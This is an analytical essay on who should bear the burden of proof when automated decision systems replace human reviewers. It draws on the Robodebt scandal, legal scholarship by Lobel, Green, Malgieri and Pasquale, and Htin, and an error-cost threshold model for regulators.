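The official watchdog did not provide the missing check either. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme and concluded that its rules reflected the legal requirements. Ministers then cited his report against their critics.

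The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman's after-the-fact review had depended on information from the organisation under review.

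The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

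SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. It puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Money can't repair all of the harm, since some recipients went without food and some died by suicide.

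The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions and suspending debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows otherwise. These measures would let someone notice a fault without waiting for each victim to find it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms that followed protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

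Robodebt's failure is evidence mainly about the burden of proof. It shows almost nothing about the accuracy of modern AI, because the software did little more than divide one number by another. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent people, but those it accused would still have had to find the missing payslips.

### What makes a gap dangerous

The severity of a single error matters most where people could die. If automation is permitted by default until harm is proven, people may have to die before it is restricted. A nominal human check is also dangerous, because a regulator may accept weaker evidence about the machine, assuming a person will step in, as happened with MCAS. For a minor decision, such as which advert to show, neither problem justifies much expense unless the errors add up.

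After-the-fact review works best if someone can reverse the decision. A platform can restore a post, and a lender can reconsider an application, although the applicant may have lost the house by then. A patient whose tumour grew for a year cannot get that time back. A reviewer has to check an irreversible decision before it takes effect, and needs enough time and authority to stop it.

Errors also differ in who can see them. Someone whose benefits stop knows at once and has a reason to complain, even if they can't tell what went wrong. A patient whom software wrongly clears has no reason to complain until symptoms appear, so complaints are a poor safeguard against wrong approvals. A human reviewer who sees only the data the software used, as with Utah's prescription renewals, may be no better at catching them.

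Speed affects the two defaults differently. Where human review is required, a reviewer with only a fraction of a second to respond can't provide a real check, however skilled they are, so a faster machine can make that review ineffective without anyone breaking the rule. Where nobody reviews the decisions, the damage depends on how quickly they accumulate and how long a fault goes unnoticed. If software makes 20,000 decisions a week and 1% are wrong, a fault found after four weeks has affected 800 people, and one found after three years has affected about 31,000.

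## Arguments about who should carry the burden

Keeping a human by default and removing one by default both leave errors that nobody is in a position to catch, so a regulator can't defend either default just by showing that the other fails. Legal scholars have variously argued that the burden of proof should fall on whoever removes the human, whoever insists on keeping one, or anyone who proposes either. They disagree more about what the machine has to match than about who should produce the evidence.

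### Making the remover prove it

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its developer obtains a licence by showing that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Regulators could start with the largest companies' most troubling systems, such as those that affect more than a million people. In an earlier version, *From Transparency to Justification*, they called this a "presumption of unlawfulness" and left open whether it should ever apply to smaller firms. The proposal covers AI in general, but the case for it, which has four main premises, also applies to removing a human check.

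One argument for putting the burden on the company is that it holds the evidence. It has the test results, the logs and usually the records of the reviewers it wants to replace, while a rejected applicant has only a letter. Wilson and colleagues note that citizen groups criticised even the EU's AI Liability Directive, before its withdrawal, for protecting commercial secrets and leaving claimants to prove causation. The premise is usually true, but it mainly supports a duty to disclose. A law can make a company hand over its records without also making it lose when the records are inconclusive. Sometimes the company doesn't have the evidence either. The FAA held the accident data that Citation owners asked for, and for most refused borrowers, nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

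The company also gains from the change, since it saves wages. Malgieri and Pasquale add that governments find jobs and growth easier to count than discrimination, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. But the people who want to keep the human may gain too. AEI's *Human by Law* asks what good a superintelligent lawyer would be if a human lawyer still has to file the motion in court. Lawyers profit from that rule and Meta saves money with its software, but neither fact shows that the rule is wrong or the software inaccurate. Self-interest is a good reason to check either side's evidence, and perhaps to make the company pay for the tests.

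A third premise is that the harm may be irreversible. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right. But delaying a safer machine can also cause irreversible harm, if the machine would have saved someone's life. The premise is stronger for institutions than for individual injuries, because a hospital that dismisses its radiologists can't quickly rebuild the team, while one that keeps its second radiologist this year can still drop the post next year.

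Users can also come to depend on a machine. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, and Malgieri and Pasquale report that many users suffered emotional distress. They think the bans were warranted, but they argue that if the systems had been checked beforehand, the authority would not have had to choose between two harms.

Finally, existing reviewers may catch errors that nobody records, so their check may be more useful than the records show. It may also be almost useless, as when Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The company can find out by logging every correction for a few months and planting known errors, but only before the reviewers leave. For that reason, this is probably the best of the four arguments for requiring evidence in advance.

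### Lobel's case for a duty to automate

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that the law should sometimes require automation and even prohibit human intervention. She wants policymakers to compare machines with people on six points: performance, access, explainability, how easily someone can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

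Lobel's main complaint is that the law holds machines to a double standard. In *The Law of AI for Good*, she criticises policymakers for demanding perfection from AI instead of comparing it with what people do. She is alarmed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's prediction that being "a lot safer than people" would not be enough for self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on certain roads and driverless cars would kill 500. A regulator that waits ten years for a car that would kill only 100 accepts 5,000 avoidable deaths.

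*A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) discusses the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument that governments often act without explicit justification, so an unexplained machine decision is less unusual than it seems. On this view, any right to a human decision has to rest on a comparison of how well people and machines decide.

Some laws do hold machines to a stricter standard than people. California's SB 1120, for example, reserves medical denials for clinicians however accurate the software is. But the law can also be more lenient towards machines. In the United States, decision-support software can reach doctors without any test of its accuracy. Treating people and machines differently can also be reasonable, because one faulty program can repeat a mistake in 100,000 cases. People and software with the same average error rate may therefore need different safeguards.

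Lobel's argument about scarcity is stronger. Researchers often compare software with two highly trained radiologists, but many patients will never have two. The eye-examination trial in young people with diabetes supports her argument, because most of those referred to an eye doctor didn't complete an examination.

Lobel also blames status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place. One way to test for it is to reverse the situation, so that software already reads every application and someone proposes hiring a reviewer who would catch 10% of its errors but introduce more errors than they catch. If nobody would hire that reviewer, it is hard to justify keeping one who performs the same way. Lobel also cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. That may be bias, but some patients may value having a person listen to them.

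Her argument weakens one common appeal to precaution, the idea that regulators should prevent serious harm without waiting for proof. If keeping the human in the loop can also kill people, a regulator can't decide whether to remove the human just by being cautious.

Lobel's argument doesn't, however, establish a default that permits automation. Her duty to automate applies once automation "has been empirically shown" to be the safest or most consistent option, and she wants policymakers to "verify capabilities", so someone still has to prove that the machine is better. Her argument is strongest against rules like SB 1120 and weakest where the evidence is inconclusive.

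### How well Lobel's examples support her

Lobel's first major example is self-driving trucks. In 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in each truck, and he vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. According to Lobel, he cited evidence that the trucks improve safety and that a human override could reduce it. But the passage she quotes from his 2024 veto message is about combining worker protection with technological leadership and contains no safety evidence.

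Lobel also cites a US government figure that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error. But people do nearly all the driving, so they will cause nearly all the crashes that come from driving errors, however safe or unsafe driverless vehicles are. A useful comparison would give crashes per million miles for driverless and human-driven trucks on similar roads. Lobel is right, though, that the possible loss of 60,000 truckers' jobs is a separate question from safety.

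Her aviation example concerns rules that let aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments have first met an accuracy requirement and the autopilot is flying. She calls these "humans-out-of-the-loop rules", but the pilots stay at the controls and can disconnect the autopilot, so they are on the loop rather than out of it. The example still shows that the law can require automation for a narrow task, which somewhat undercuts her claim that virtually no such requirements exist.

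In criminal justice, Lobel cites COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. She says the evidence shows that such tools reduce overall racial bias. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites American studies in which judges given risk scores frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. As a result, using the scores made racial disparities in pretrial detention worse.

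Both could be right, because a score can be less biased than the judges who use it. Lobel might answer that this is a reason to remove the judge. But a criminal sentence depends on more than the chance of another arrest, so accurate predictions alone wouldn't qualify software to choose it.

Her child welfare example has a similar problem. She cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools helped caseworkers investigate abuse and neglect and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. Green cites an evaluation of another tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff could override many of its errors. Both studies support giving caseworkers better tools, and the second also supports keeping the caseworkers.

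Clearing old criminal records is a much better example. Many people who are legally eligible to have their records cleared never apply. Lobel draws on Colleen Chien's argument that automation could move this paperwork from the individual to the state. Where eligibility depends on fixed rules, such as the type of offence and the years since conviction, a human has little to judge. Bad data could still cause the software to miss someone, but that person could apply as before.

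Several of her other examples don't involve removing a check. Software that drafts patent applications or makes government documents searchable can be useful without anyone giving up the power to stop a bad decision.

### Green's demand for two justifications

Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks governments should have to justify both using an algorithm and relying on a person to oversee it. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All three approaches assume that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concluded that most research contradicted this.

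He also argues that the promise of oversight helps agencies adopt algorithms they otherwise couldn't defend. Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, so investigators would have to reject nearly every match. After they arrested a man because of an obviously wrong match, the chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators.

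Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to show that its algorithm suits the decision. This depends on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for a decision with those stakes:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only human, with the algorithm used where research shows that it helps | Only human |
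| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only algorithmic | Mostly or only human, with the algorithm used where research shows that it helps |

Clearing records under fixed rules could belong in the bottom left, while sentencing belongs on the right however accurate the prediction.

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experimenting first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the job. After launch, the agency would monitor how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. The starting assumption would be that human oversight is "likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise".

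The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Canada has adopted part of this approach. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a human must make the final decision when a federal system falls into either of the two highest impact levels. Since 2023, agencies have also had to publish their impact assessment and the findings of a peer review before launch. Critics can examine these documents but can't veto the launch. By requiring a human at the highest levels, Canada also assumes that human involvement is beneficial, which Green wants agencies to prove.

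Under Green's proposal, an agency could no longer meet its burden of proof by pointing to a human reviewer, as the other positions allow. But the proposal favors people over machines, because when the evidence for an algorithm is weak, people decide alone even if nobody has tested how well they do it. Lobel's complaint about double standards applies here, although Green says that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean leaving a bad process unchanged. Public approval also can't establish that a system is accurate, and a majority may approve one whose mistakes fall on a minority.

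### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

A company that removes a human check often buys its software from another company, so "the remover" may be two organisations that blame each other. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published by Harvard's technology law journal, proposes separate duties for each.

The deployer would have to give its overseers a job they can do. For example, a court could make judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. Green mentions this as one of the few techniques that seem to help. The deployer would also have to train staff on how the system fails as well as how it works.

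The developer would have to show that the system is robust and that people can oversee it. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The developer and the deployer would both have to monitor the system after launch, and the deployer would report failures and near misses to a central database.

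Htin builds on an American test for negligence, under which a company is at fault if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. If a warning feature would cost $200,000 and prevent a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, the expected harm is $500,000 and the developer should have included it. Htin argues that the developer can usually add such features for less than it would cost every customer to make up for their absence. Customers can also be unable to fulfill a duty to check. If a hospital buys software because it finds patterns in scans that doctors can't see, the doctors can't verify those patterns by looking at the scan.

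This division suits the facts better than placing the whole burden on one company. A developer can't control whether a hospital allows its doctors 20 seconds or five minutes per scan, and a hospital can't redesign the model. The weak point is that the developer can rebut the presumption with paperwork showing that it followed a standard, which doesn't prove that the software is accurate or that overseers catch its mistakes. The duties also take effect mainly through lawsuits, which begin after someone has been hurt.

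### The error-cost rule

None of these scholars says how confident a regulator should be before it allows the human to be removed. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard solution, which Pauker and Kassirer developed. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

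For automation, let p be the regulator's confidence that the machine is good enough. Rightly removing the human gains B, and wrongly removing them costs H. Removal does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B)

If H is 9 and B is 1, the regulator needs to be more than 90% confident. If H is 1 and B is 9, anything above 10% is enough.

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) applies similar reasoning to licences, merger approvals and other decisions about future conduct. He suspects that the ordinary civil standard of 50% is popular largely because it is an obvious number to settle on. Under the error-cost rule, it is correct only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. He also points out that high stakes don't by themselves justify a strict standard. If H is 900 and B is 100, the threshold is still 90%.

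The rule can also reveal the assumptions behind an existing standard. The drug regulators' interval effectively requires 97.5% confidence, which makes sense under this rule if a wrong approval does 39 times as much harm as a right one does good. The hospital trial with 400 patients per group gave about 94% confidence. That would be enough if a wrong removal did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, but not if it did 39 times as much.

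A system can pass a test without reaching the threshold. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed systems are good enough, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It passes 18 good systems and 16 bad ones, so the regulator should be only 53% confident that a system that passes is good enough. If H is 9 and B is 1, the regulator needs a much better test.

Kaplow notes that the default matters in this analysis only for breaking ties, which is true if everyone agrees on p, H and B. In practice, a company and its critics can reach confidence levels of 95% and 60% from the same trial, or there may be no trial. The default then determines whose estimate prevails until better evidence arrives.

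### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose a platform replaces its reviewers, which saves 100,000 customers $10 each and costs ten wrongly suspended shop owners $50,000 each. The total gain is $1 million and the total loss is $500,000, so the change looks worthwhile. The platform could compensate the owners and still come out ahead, but the rule doesn't require it to.

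The people at risk may also value the outcomes differently than the regulator does. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the medical threshold according to how much a patient minds a treatment's harms compared with those of the disease. If patients think a wrongly removed check is twice as bad as the regulator assumed, H rises from 9 to 18 and the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%.

The simple rule also treats the choice as permanent, although a regulator can often try the machine on a small scale first. Suppose the harm from using a bad machine (H) is 9, the benefit from using a good one (B) is 1, and the regulator is 70% confident that the machine is good enough. Removing the human everywhere has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0, so the regulator should refuse. But if the regulator tries the machine on 2% of cases, the expected loss during the trial is only 0.04. If the trial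 reliably shows whether the machine is good enough, there is a 70% chance of gaining the remaining 98% of the benefit. The trial is therefore worth about 0.65, which is better than removing the human everywhere or never trying the machine.

No real trial is that informative, and one on 2% of cases could easily miss a rare disaster. The regulator must also be able to stop the trial. Still, the example shows why a company that hasn't proved its case can still be allowed to test its software on a small scale, and why a company that refuses to do so deserves little sympathy when it complains about the burden of proof.

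Some objections don't depend on accuracy. Green argues that uses such as police facial recognition should be banned, because better accuracy could make surveillance more effective without making it more just. A benefits claimant may likewise have a right to put their case to a person before they lose their income, even if software would reach the right answer more often. Lobel thinks current policy gives privacy too much priority over other rights and goals. The error-cost rule can't settle that dispute. If a society recognises such a right, a company may not override it just because its software does better in tests.

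### When the machine is already in place

Once a machine has replaced the human, bringing the human back has costs of its own. The organisation has to hire and train people, and its customers may have to wait longer. Call this cost C. Restoring the human is worthwhile on average if

p < (H − C) / (H + B)

If H is 9, B is 1 and C is 2, the regulator should remove the human only when its confidence in the machine exceeds 90%, and restore the human only when that confidence falls below 70%. Between those levels, it should keep whichever arrangement is already in place, so some preference for the status quo is rational.

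But the company can influence C. If it dismisses all its reviewers and closes the training programme, C might rise to 5, and the threshold for bringing people back would fall to 40%. This would make the machine harder to remove without improving it. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to keep some trained staff, who could also audit a random sample of decisions.

Whoever wants the human back usually has much less information than the company. A recipient of a false Robodebt notice could show that one debt was wrong, but not how often the method failed, so it would be unreasonable to make them prove the system's overall error rate. They could instead be asked for enough evidence to make a wider fault plausible, such as a group of similar complaints. The company would then have to prove again that the machine was good enough, and it would lose if the evidence was inconclusive.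 The regulator could require new evidence for each challenge so that a competitor or a union couldn't force endless retests.

Htin's failure database would help people meet that first requirement by letting them cite failures at other companies. Htin would also treat a developer as negligent if it left a known fault unrepaired, because a software update usually costs much less than recalling a physical product. But an update can undermine the original evidence. Htin cites the FDA's approach to medical devices, in which a manufacturer specifies changes in advance and explains how it will validate them. Changes outside such a plan are a good reason to put the burden back on the company without waiting for a complaint.

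Lobel's demand for a comparison also applies when a human is put back in the loop. The reviewers who beat the software five years ago may have retired or lost practice, and the software may have improved. The regulator should compare the software with the people the organisation could put back to work.
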